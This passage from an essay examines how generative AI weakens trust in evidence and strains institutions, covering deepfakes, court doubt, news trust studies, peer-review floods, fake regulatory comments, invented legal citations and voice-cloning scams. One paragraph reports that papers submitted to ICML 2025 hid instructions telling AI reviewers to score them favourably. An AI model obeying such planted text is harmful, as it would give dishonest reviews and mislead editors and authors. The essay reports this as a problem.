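Mohamed compared this with the response to an actual deepfake. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-made recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. About 82% of 106 popular comments expressed distrust and 9% expressed trust, but only about 10% of the reasons for distrust mentioned AI. Many commenters attacked the presenter's motives, and some accepted the recording as genuine and argued that the army was right.

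Most commenters were correct both times, but their reasons may not help them next time. "Too good to be AI" becomes a worse argument as voice generators improve, and a dislike of the source will lead people to reject genuine recordings as well as fake ones. The comments are also weak evidence about the public, since Mohamed studied only the most-liked replies to two posts.

The case still shows that a liar's dividend is not automatic, since a politician whom people already distrust may gain nothing by blaming AI. People with good intentions can also create confusion. According to Mohamed, members of the public made another AI-generated recording, of Hemedti plotting with civilian leaders, as satire or to raise awareness. Others later shared it as real, and national television helped to spread it.

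### Doubt as a tactic in court

Ardol's critics could dismiss his denial in a sentence, but a court has to examine such a claim and give reasons, which can help a defendant even if the judges eventually reject the claim.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines this problem at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. Social media videos have become important to the court's work, as a 2017 arrest warrant in a Libyan case showed. They can still be available when witnesses are dead, displaced or too frightened to testify. Dashti calls the objection that such a video may be AI-made "synthetic doubt". For example, a commander recorded giving an unlawful order could claim that someone cloned his voice. Even if the claim fails, it may delay the trial and force the prosecution to pay for experts.

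Prosecutors cannot always use a technical test to prove that a file is genuine. A digital fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed since investigators collected it, but not that it was genuine when somebody first posted it. Messaging apps also remove information about where and when a phone recorded a video, so a genuine clip may look suspicious. Provenance records show where a file came from and how it was changed. Dashti treats these records and detection software as useful context that cannot establish on its own whether a file is genuine.

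The court can't simply tell the defendant to prove that a video is fake, because its founding treaty puts the burden of proof on the prosecution. If it ordered a full forensic examination whenever a defendant mentioned AI, however, trials could become very slow and expensive. Dashti proposes three steps:

1. The side that presents the video gives basic evidence of where it came from and that it is authentic.
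2. The side that objects gives a specific reason for doubt. For example, the shadows may not fit the alleged time of day.
3. The judges order as much further examination as the reason and the importance of the video justify.

The second step should be easy enough for a defence team that has little money and may have no expert or access to the original file. The defendant still doesn't have to prove anything about the video. The court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so Dashti illustrates the proposal with hypothetical cases, and nobody knows how well it would work.

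### Less trust but more readers

Outside a courtroom, people can respond to doubt by choosing their sources more carefully. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, studied this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper where one of them works.

In early 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which ones AI had generated. The other group saw real pictures and had to identify the countries where they were taken. The AI group answered 28% of the questions correctly, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The comparison group answered 88% correctly.

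The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, from about 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Trust across six news outlets and social media platforms fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell too, but only from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Yet the researchers could follow the browsing of about 6,000 participants, and those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days than the comparison group. The increase faded, but after five months about 3% of the AI group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the comparison group. The researchers put this at roughly a third fewer cancellations and estimate that it would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. However, the quiz did not change how much people said they were willing to pay.

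Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and compare sources. AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit the damage by checking its material. Suppose 2% of the pictures in a newspaper mislead a reader, compared with 10% of those in a free social media feed. After AI fakes spread, the figures rise to 4% and 40%. The reader is right to trust the newspaper a little less. But the gap has grown from 8 to 36 percentage points, so a newspaper subscription is worth more to her.

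The newspaper benefits only if it is better than other outlets at keeping fakes out. If AI raised the share of misleading pictures from 2% to 32% in the newspaper and from 10% to 40% in the feed, the reader might decide that the difference wasn't worth paying for. In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on checking. The better ones spend more and can then charge higher prices. Readers who can't afford those prices would have to rely on sources that are getting worse.

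The people in the experiment already trusted the newspaper almost as much as the scale allowed. Someone who trusts no newspaper has no similar source to rely on, and might respond to the same quiz by reading less news.

It is also unclear how long the change in attitudes lasts. In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust. The survey was precise enough to rule out an effect on concern as large as the original one. But it could hardly have detected a rise in trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, because the average was already 2.997 out of 3.

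### Why surveys can't show that AI lowered trust

The two *Süddeutsche Zeitung* surveys do not establish that AI drove people from weak sources towards strong ones, because the surveys had different participants. Between early 2025 and February 2026, average trust in the paper rose from 2.90 to 3.00, while trust in the tabloid *Bild* fell from 0.79 to 0.54 and trust in Instagram from 0.74 to 0.53. But the second group may have liked the paper more from the start. Concern about misinformation was also slightly lower in the second survey, which would be odd if AI were alarming people more each year.

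Even if a survey questioned similar people each year, it would be hard to tell how much AI had changed their trust in news. An election, a war or a scandal at a broadcaster can also change a country's trust in news. AI tools reached most countries at about the same time, so researchers have no similar population without AI for comparison.

Trust in the media may also have begun to decline too early for generative AI to explain it. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, among participants who had read about a scandal but seen no denial, 28% said in February 2021 that they trusted the media. In November 2022, the figure was 23% among people from the same recruitment platform. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. The figure had been 33% in May 2021, so some of the change may be chance. Someone who saw only the February 2021 figure and a low one from 2026 could easily blame AI for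 the whole difference.

People worried about fake images before today's AI tools existed. In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 90% of respondents said that altered videos and images cause confusion.

Experiments avoid these problems because researchers randomly choose who learns about AI. An experiment can show that a quiz changed people's trust, but not how much trust a whole country has lost since 2022.

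### Well-aimed doubt and general distrust

Suppose two people each look at ten genuine pictures and ten fakes. Both reject nine of the fakes, but the first also rejects one genuine picture and the second rejects nine. Only the first person can tell fakes from genuine pictures, while the second has become distrustful in general. A study that counted only the fakes people caught would give them the same score.

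Warnings about AI can produce the second kind of doubt. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how AI tools can create a fake news article and a photo-realistic picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another learned how the same tools can make art, such as a poem, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four of them genuine, and said whether each event had happened.

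People who saw the Putin video had 16% higher odds of calling an item false than people who saw no video. If half of people would otherwise reject an item, about 54% would reject it after seeing the video. The effect was similar for genuine and fake items, and the video did not make people better at telling them apart. Some participants wrote that they no longer knew what to believe. The art video had no clear effect compared with no video, but its results did not differ clearly from those of the Putin video either.

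The effect was small, and the groups did not clearly differ on a separate measure of their general tendency to call news false. But the experiment tested only one warning, and people see many such warnings in the news.

People can also doubt the wrong videos because they judge a video by how it looks. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) added a ghostly double image to a genuine educational video. Viewers found its claims less credible, although the words were the same. A viewer who reacts this way might doubt genuine phone footage from a war because it is blurry, and believe a polished fake.

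The video in the Canadian experiment warned people about fakes but gave them no advice on spotting them. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short kinds of training in a trial with 1,200 Americans. One group read tips about common mistakes in AI images, such as extra fingers and impossible shadows. Another read the same tips with pictures, including one of a man whose reflection brushes its teeth with the wrong arm. Of the other three groups, one played a game based on the tips, one practised on ten images with feedback, and one read how image generators work. Everyone then judged ten fake and five real images.

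The illustrated tips worked best. People who saw them recognised 74% of the fakes, while people with no training recognised 61%. Tips without pictures raised the figure to 69%. The game, the practice and the explanation did not clearly help. After two weeks, the group with illustrated tips still did slightly better than the untrained group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

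Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training did not reduce trust in real images, but their evidence for this is less firm. People given illustrated tips recognised 80% of the real images, while untrained people recognised 84%. The difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real fall of several percentage points.

Even a small fall in the share of genuine pictures people accept would matter, because most pictures in the news are genuine. Suppose a person sees 1,000 pictures, 50 of them fake. If the trial's figures held exactly, training would help her catch about 6 more fakes, but she would also reject 38 more genuine pictures. The trial can't show whether this would happen, since two thirds of its images were fake and participants knew that some would be fake.

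The illustrated tips had better results in a second study of 600 people. They raised recognition of fakes from 68% to 81%, while recognition of real images stayed at 83%. The improvement was still clear after two weeks. The game also helped people catch fakes this time, but it reduced their recognition of real images from 83% to 75%.

These results suggest that people can get better at telling which pictures to doubt if someone shows them what to look for. The tips will need updating, however, because they describe mistakes that newer image generators may not make. Someone who has learned to count fingers may put too much trust in a fake with the right number. It's safer to check where a picture came from, for example by searching for earlier copies, but people would have to spend time doing this for every picture they doubted.

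## What AI-written submissions do to institutions

Unlike someone who can scroll past a picture they doubt, a journal has to decide on every paper it receives, and a court on every lawsuit, because other people rely on those decisions. The fourth premise of the argument is that institutions work worse when signals lose their value. AI also creates a simpler problem by giving institutions far more to read.

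### How effort limited what came in

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes institutions as systems that process information in three stages. People first submit demands, preferences and facts, for example by voting, suing or commenting on a proposed rule. The institution then weighs this input under its own procedures. Finally, it announces a decision, which people can contest or use to judge what to submit next time.

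When drivers write to a city office to appeal parking fines, clerks compare their accounts with the rules and give each driver an answer with reasons. The office also learns from the appeals. If thirty drivers in a month say that a tree hides the same sign, someone can trim the tree.

The office can cope partly because appealing takes effort. A driver who knows she parked illegally won't usually spend an evening arguing otherwise. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this effort an implicit filter, which keeps submissions to a number that staff can read. The filter is unfair, since it also stops drivers who have a good case but write badly or work two jobs.

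People could overwhelm an office before AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for public records that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. But this took many people acting together. With AI, one person can write thousands of different, plausible letters, and thousands of people who don't know each other can each write one because it takes only a minute.

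### An office with five times as many letters

Suppose the parking office can read 1,000 appeals a month and used to receive 1,000, of which 400 were justified. Another 200 drivers had a good case but never appealed. Then chatbots make appeals easy to write, and the office receives 5,000 a month. All 600 drivers with a good case now appeal, along with 4,400 who have a bad one.

The office could read a random 1,000 appeals and reject the rest, have an AI system pass the promising ones to the clerks, or charge a fee. Suppose the AI system passes on 90% of the justified appeals and 10% of the others, which gives the clerks 980 to read. Suppose also that the fee cuts the total to 1,000 but deters half the drivers with justified appeals.

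| What the office does | Justified appeals the clerks read | Good cases nobody hears | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 200 | Drivers who found writing hard |
| Reads a random 1,000 | 120 | 480 | Whoever is unlucky |
| Lets AI sort the appeals | 540 | 60 | Drivers whose letters the system misjudges |
| Charges a fee | 300 | 300 | Drivers who can't spare the money |

Sorting by AI gives a better result here than the office had before anyone used a chatbot, but only if the system is accurate enough. If it recognised only 60% of the justified appeals, the clerks would see 360 of them, fewer than before. If it passed on 30% of the unjustified appeals, the clerks would again have more than they could read.

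The 60 drivers it misses may also share a trait, such as an unusual way of writing, so the same people could lose every time. If the city doesn't publish its reasons for the sorting, they have nothing to contest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that any sorting system becomes a high-stakes filter for that reason. They also expect overloaded agencies to add complicated forms and paid priority channels, which favour people with more resources. In the extreme case, an agency might seek to suspend its legal duty to respond.

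No driver has a reason to hold back for the sake of the others. Economists call this a congestion game. People share a limited resource, in this case the clerks' attention, and each gains by using more of it.

AI-written submissions can cause three separate problems. There may be too many of them, even if all are honest and good. They may be worse than what people sent before. Or they may come from someone other than the person named on them. Checking every sender's passport could solve the last problem, but an office might still have 5,000 letters to read.

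In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan lists 50 kinds of communication that AI has made nearly effortless to produce, including insurance claims, patent applications, petitions and music demos. The damage varies greatly, depending on how quickly the recipient can recognise a bad submission and what happens if nobody does.

### A journal that kept its standards

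Some of the best evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers check one another's papers before publication, because journals keep records of what they reject. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 new submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026 at their own journal, *Organization Science*, a leading publication in management research.

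Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023 (leaving out the second December of each period). The Covid-19 pandemic had caused a rise of about 20%. To see how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers used Pangram, a detection program that scores each abstract from 0 to 100% by how much of it appears to be AI-written. Papers with little or no AI writing became less common after ChatGPT's release, so papers with more AI writing account for the whole increase.

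The journal's editors first decide whether a paper deserves review. If it does, other researchers read it, and the editors then reject it or invite the authors to revise it. The results for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release were:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
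| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI didn't hurt a paper's chances, but the editors invited revisions of only 15 of the 473 papers with the highest AI-detector scores. They probably weren't reacting to the AI use itself, since they made most of these decisions without seeing detector scores. The heavily AI-written papers were harder to read, with longer words and more jargon, although they used less passive voice. Poor style doesn't explain all of the rejections, because papers with more AI writing did worse than equally readable papers with less.

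When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, a paper's AI score was no longer clearly related to editors' decisions, so their findings don't prove that using AI makes a paper worse. The researchers who rely on AI most may be people whose papers would have done poorly in review anyway, and who can now submit more of them.

Universities give researchers a reason to submit more papers. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. One study matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar records before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions rose more at the schools that had responded more strongly to the ranking. The measure is rough, but the result suggests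 that AI made it easier to do what universities were already rewarding.

So far, the journal's problem is mostly extra work. Its editors caught most of the weak papers, but they had to read them to do so. They sent about ten heavily AI-written papers to reviewers for every one they wanted revised, compared with about five for papers with little AI writing. Editors and reviewers are volunteers, and Gartenberg and colleagues say they are getting tired.

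The records can't show how many good papers tired editors rejected. They also contain little evidence of uses of AI that leave no trace in the writing, such as analysing data.

### A conference that recruited its authors

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in AI research, has grown much faster. According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), it reviewed 1,565 papers in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews rose even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859, or from about three per paper to about four. ICLR managed this partly by requiring every submission to have an author registered to review.

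AI can't be responsible for all of this growth, because some of it came before 2022 and interest in AI research has grown enormously for other reasons. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that the conference's counts don't show that automation caused the increase. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, cites Knight's estimate that submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterwards. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase but doesn't prove it.

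A conference can fill its list of reviewers by recruiting authors, but those recruits may not read the papers carefully. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. If those reviews were spread among papers at random, a paper with four reviews would have a 61% chance of getting at least one. Its author would then receive a judgement that was presented as a reviewer's but that no reviewer had formed. This is a form of false identity, even though the reviewer is a real, registered person.

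Having several reviewers is useful because different people notice different faults. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measures how much the criticisms in different reviews of the same ICLR paper overlap. The overlap was 9.1% for the 2025 conference, 12.0% for 2026 and 21.3% for 2027. Overlap isn't bad in itself, since most reviewers could be right to mention the same serious flaw. But a rise this fast would be surprising if the papers had simply become easier to criticise. If reviewers are consulting similar models, three reviews that make the same complaint may give an editor only one independent opinion.

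More than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI involvement, according to its AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III*. Heavily AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data. This is unfortunate because Wang and colleagues conclude that AI has reduced the effort of checking evidence less than that of any other part of research.

Some authors have tried to exploit machine reviewers. Papers at another AI conference, ICML 2025, contained hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable score. A human reader wouldn't see these instructions, so an author risks little by adding them unless somebody searches the file.

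### Whether peer review makes worse decisions

A conference can handle a surge in submissions and still choose worse papers. Wang and colleagues describe Knight's evidence that this may have happened at ICLR, where acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations in a sample of 18,787 submissions. Knight suggests that reviewers can give each paper less attention and that polished writing no longer helps them find the good ones. But citations also depend on fashion and luck, and recent papers have had little time to be cited.

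Other evidence is more reassuring. According to *MELD* (2026), ICLR's acceptance rate in 2024 and 2025 varied little with how AI-like the writing in a paper's abstract was, except that the most AI-like tenth did worse. In 2025, ICLR accepted about 39% of that tenth, compared with about 43% of papers in the middle of the range. Among papers with similar ratings, those with more AI-flagged reviews were not consistently more or less likely to be accepted.

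The clearest failure is in health research. Anyone can download the data from NHANES, a large US survey that combines interviews with medical examinations. A researcher can pick one habit and one disease, test whether they are correlated and write up the result. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites research showing that such papers appeared at a steady rate for nearly a decade, then became about 47 times as frequent around the time language models became widely available.

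Many of these papers passed peer review although someone had already published the same analysis. Wang and colleagues cite a check of 3,465 papers on selected pairs of habits and diseases, which found 411 to be effectively redundant. The same researchers also produced three differently worded papers of this kind in about two hours each, and none was similar enough to any single source to trigger a plagiarism warning. Each paper may look sound to a reviewer who doesn't know about the others, so journals' decisions in this field seem to have got worse.

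Conferences are also using AI to improve reviews. In a randomised trial covering 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to 18,946 of them. Reviewers revised 5,031 reviews as a result, and judges found the revised versions clearer and more informative. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added a labelled, unscored AI review to the human reviews of each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers, all in less than a day. Survey respondents often preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy.

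In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* argues that journals should design a new process from scratch instead of adjusting the existing one.

### Public comments on new rules

Before a US government agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft, let anyone comment on it, and respond to the significant points. It isn't supposed to count the comments as votes, so one engineer who explains why a valve will fail at low temperatures should matter more than a thousand people who only say they dislike the rule.

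Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million under invented names, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had used millions of real people's names without their consent.

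Investigators could recognise many of those comments by their repeated sentences. AI can give every comment its own wording, complaints and spelling mistakes. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, detection programs become less reliable when someone paraphrases or lightly edits the text, and an agency has to choose between a strict filter that rejects comments from real citizens and a lenient one that accepts many AI-written ones.

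Checking identities would have stopped most of the 2017 fakes. But if a million real people each asked a chatbot to object on their behalf, the agency would still have to find the engineer's point about the valve among their comments. If it used AI to summarise them, the summary could leave out a technical objection like this because so few comments would raise it.

It is hard to say whether floods of comments have led to worse regulations. Agencies often have strong views before they ask for comments, so the 2017 repeal might have gone ahead even if every comment had been genuine. The floods more clearly add work for staff, who have to process the comments even when they suspect that most are worthless, because an agency that ignores a significant one may lose in court.

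### Court filings that cite invented cases

In American courts, lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. In 2023, a passenger's lawyers in an injury case against the airline Avianca cited several decisions that did not exist. One of them had asked ChatGPT for cases and believed the answers. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, the judge asked for copies, and the passenger's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

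A single court filing that cites an invented case can do harm by itself, whereas a flood of comments does harm through volume. If someone does check the citation, they can easily detect the invention by looking it up in a legal database, which takes less work than checking a weak argument in a management paper.

Courts depend on lawyers to check what they file. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, and a judge can punish her if she was careless. Her signature used to be decent evidence that somebody had read the cases. Now it may only show that somebody generated the filing with AI, although the threat of punishment still gives lawyers a reason to check it.

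In the Avianca case, the system worked, though it took extra letters, hearings and hours. It worked less well in a Georgia divorce case, where the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on cases that don't exist, and the trial judge signed it. An appeals court threw the order out in June 2025 and fined the lawyer. If the wife had been unable to afford an appeal, the order might have stood.

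Errors can also start inside the court. In October 2025, two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to help draft orders, which the judges had withdrawn because of serious mistakes. Invented citations are a small part of what courts handle, and nobody knows how many go unnoticed. The Georgia case shows that the usual safeguard can fail when the lawyer and the judge each assume that someone else has checked the citations.

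### Bug reports to volunteers

Curl, a free program for moving data over the internet, runs inside billions of phones, cars and televisions. Its small team of maintainers used to pay people who reported security flaws. By 2025, they were receiving many AI-written reports that described a flaw in convincing technical language but were wrong. The share of reports that turned out to be correct fell from more than 15% to less than 5%.

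When 15% of reports identified a real flaw, the maintainers had to investigate about seven reports to find one, compared with twenty at 5%. A false report could take hours because they had to show that the alleged attack didn't work. At the end of January 2026, they stopped paying rewards. This removed the reason to send in guesses, but it also ended payment for people who did careful work.

The maintainers could still tell which flaws were real, so their decisions took more work but were not obviously worse. A report of a dangerous flaw might have waited longer behind false ones. Most people who sent false reports weren't pretending to be someone else, so identity checks would have helped little.

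The problem was that people sent in false reports without checking what their AI tools had produced, which left that work to the maintainers. In 2025, the same maintainers fixed dozens of real bugs that one researcher had found with AI tools. That researcher knew enough to judge the tools' output before passing it on.

In each of these cases, AI made submissions easier to produce than to check. Institutions did best when they could check a claim conclusively, as with a citation or an alleged bug. Peer reviewers have no such test for whether a paper is worth publishing, and agencies have none for whether a comment reflects what people want.

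### The argument that AI destroys institutions from within

An office that can't keep up with AI-written submissions may decide to use AI itself. Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) think this would make things worse. Their essay *How AI Destroys Institutions*, since published in the *UC Law Journal*, calls AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press, even when people use it as its makers intended.

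Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, which organisations such as hospitals and courts put into practice. An institution needs people who know their work, understand its rules and are willing to question them. They argue that AI undermines expertise, cuts short the process of making decisions and isolates people from one another.

**Expertise.** Hartzog and Silbey conclude that handing decisions to an AI system harms an institution whether the system works well or not. Suppose the parking office lets an AI system decide appeals. If the system is good enough, the city won't replace the clerks who retire, and nobody will learn from them which streets have confusing signs. If it makes mistakes, the remaining clerks will spend their time correcting them.

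They support this with a survey in which office workers said they thought less critically when they used AI, and with reports that an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration had cited studies that don't exist. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't show that any institution has lost its expertise. The dilemma also leaves out uses that save time without replacing judgement, such as a program that checks whether cited cases exist, which would give a judge more time to read the real ones.

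Professional Go players took new ideas from AlphaGo, which is a counterexample to Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas. That part of the premise is weak, but the concern about training new clerks doesn't depend on it. A system that decided every appeal brilliantly would give beginners even less to practise on.

**Decisions.** Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who gets a letter demanding $100,000 in unpaid tax. The tax office can't explain how its AI system calculated the amount but assumes the amount is right. The taxpayer can't challenge the reasoning, and nobody can tell whether the system would treat a similar person the same way. In effect, whoever designed the system has made choices that officials used to make and defend in public.

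People inside an institution can also refuse to follow its rules. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass on the report, which turned out to be false. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an AI system would have nothing at stake and no reason to defy its superiors.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that human officials don't always give their real reasons either. But a court can question an official under oath, and nobody has a reliable way to cross-examine an AI system. A system can also decide millions of cases, too many for anyone to review one by one, while an official decides hundreds. These differences make the second premise the strongest, though it applies mainly where AI makes the decision. The premise has less force if the parking office uses AI only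 to choose which appeals clerks read first, and more if nobody looks at the appeals the AI puts last.

**Isolation.** People learn to trust and argue with one another by working together. Hartzog and Silbey fear that people will work together less if they take their questions to a chatbot that usually agrees with them. Their essay cites a survey of people who had received "workslop" from colleagues, meaning AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to fix it. About half thought the sender was less capable than they had thought before, and 42% thought the sender was less trustworthy.

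This shows that careless use of AI can sour relations between colleagues, but it gives little support to Hartzog and Silbey's further prediction that democracy will decline. They draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that Americans had been withdrawing from clubs, committees and community life since the 1960s. AI can't have started that trend, though it may make it worse.

### What AI should be compared with

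Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract quoted by Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to have ideal institutions in mind, such as universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that hold the powerful to account. Real institutions often fall short of these ideals, so AI could improve a court even if the court still fell short of the ideal.

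The comparison matters most for people who currently get no help. In the legal review journal Jotwell, Paul Horwitz quotes Perlman's point that imperfect AI help looks different when the alternative is no help at all rather than a competent lawyer. Consider a tenant who has five days to answer an eviction notice and can't afford a lawyer. A chatbot might give her a useful defence or an invented case. Without it, she might not answer, and in many courts she would then lose automatically.

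Horwitz thinks the disagreement is partly about how to treat risk. Perlman wants to weigh the harms and benefits of each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey think the loss of institutions would be so severe and hard to reverse that society should guard against it before the evidence is complete. Perlman's approach suits bug reports, where a team can change its rules in a week. Guarding against harm early makes more sense for something like training judges, since a country that stopped producing experienced judges would need decades to replace them.

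Other readers accept more of the essay but want a narrower claim. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus praises it highly but hopes the final title will say "Generative AI", because its criticisms fit current systems and not every possible AI. But Hartzog and Silbey also include older systems that predict crime or moderate posts, so their claim is broader than Marcus's preferred title.

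### People who can now be heard

The 200 drivers who had a good case but never wrote are hypothetical, but people like them exist. Someone may have a valid complaint but too little English to make it, or a good research idea but no colleague who can comment on a draft. The effort of writing a submission was a barrier for such people, however good their complaint or idea was.

Thiel's *In defense of more and better AI* (2026), a reply to the *Organization Science* study, argues that AI isn't the root of every problem in academic life and could help remove long-standing barriers. A randomised experiment by Wang and colleagues supports her. It covered 31,020 papers posted online, and researchers who received AI feedback were about 13% more likely to revise their paper within a month. The effect was larger for authors with less access to established networks of colleagues.

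Fluent prose alone doesn't seem to be enough to get a paper reviewed. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language were about 32 percentage points more likely to have a paper rejected without review, after allowing for AI use. Using AI to write did not reduce this gap. Perhaps the editors were reacting to the topic or theory rather than the English, or perhaps the heavy style of AI writing cancelled out the benefit of correct grammar.

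The same tools can help institutions read more. In the parking example, the office heard 540 justified appeals with AI, compared with 400 before. An agency could use AI to group a million comments by argument and give its staff one good version of each argument. The staff would still need to read a random sample of the originals to find out what the system had left out.

Many institutions were losing trust before ChatGPT existed. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", and Horwitz describes AI as an accelerant "poured over a house that’s already on fire". He gives an example from 2020, when news reporters at the *New York Times* protested against the opinion editor, James Bennet, and the publisher gave in to them, even though the paper keeps its news and opinion pages separate. To Horwitz, this showed that people had already stopped respecting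 the roles a newspaper depends on.

Slow and costly institutions also give people a reason to use AI against them. A driver who waits eight months for an answer about a $60 fine may see nothing wrong with having a chatbot send a second and third appeal.

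## Why this damage is harder to detect than direct harm

A 71-year-old man in Houston answered a call from someone who sounded exactly like his son and said he had been arrested for drunk driving. A second caller, posing as a public defender, told the father to pay $15,000 in bail through a cryptocurrency machine. According to FOX 26's *71-year-old Houstonian loses $15K to AI voice cloning scam*, the father became suspicious when the second caller asked for more money. He went to the public defender's office and learned that nobody of that name worked there. The police couldn't trace the calls, but they knew who the victim was and exactly how much he had lost, and they had four deposit receipts.

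Sometimes investigators also find suspects. In November 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people accused of using AI to imitate company bosses and persuade employees to transfer more than $129 million. The Pulse of NH's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* lists losses by victim, including $4,829,580 from a hospital system in Missouri. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom have arrested all three. One of them allegedly kept a handwritten script for sounding like a lawyer, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake CEOs and Lawyers Tricked Companies Worldwide Into Sending $129M*.

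Officials can add up such losses. The FBI's total for AI-related scams in 2025 is more than $893 million (Duffy, 2026, *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise*).

An employer who can no longer learn anything from cover letters has no record of the harm. She hires someone slightly worse than she would have hired in 2021 and never meets the better applicant, who gets a rejection he might have got anyway. She has no culprit to identify either, because the other applicants only used a legal tool to write their letters. A bystander whose genuine video nobody believes at least knows that something has gone wrong, but can't tell whether AI is the reason.

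People who look for the damage can also miss it if they judge one item at a time. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assesses 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. The fact-checking charity and the University of Westminster judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading, but only 46 had a substantive potential for specific consequences such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. So at least 48 misleading items had little or no such potential. Full Fact still counts them as giving the public more reason to distrust information. (The sample wasn't random, so these shares may not hold for AI misinformation in general.)

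### Five obstacles to measuring it

Researchers measure a drug's effects by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who didn't. AI also affects people who don't use it, so researchers may have no unaffected group for comparison. After Freelancer.com launched its letter-writing tool, Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 69.8% for letters written with the tool and by 35.8% for letters written without it. A researcher who treated the unassisted letters as unaffected would have found only about half of the decline in the assisted ones. Cui and colleagues could measure the rest because they had records from before the launch.

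AI's effect is also hard to isolate because many causes act at once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, an applicant's chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each essay that a detector flagged as AI-written. The difference shrank to 1.5 points after the researchers adjusted for about 400 facts about applicants and their previous universities. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect other differences between applicants who used AI and those who didn't. Surveys of trust in news have the same problem, but lack such detailed data to correct for it.

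Damage can also take years to appear. Suppose the essays stopped helping that school find good students in the round that closed in December 2023. The programme takes two years, so the students admitted in that round would graduate in 2026, after the school had chosen two more classes. It would take even longer to learn whether they made good civil servants.

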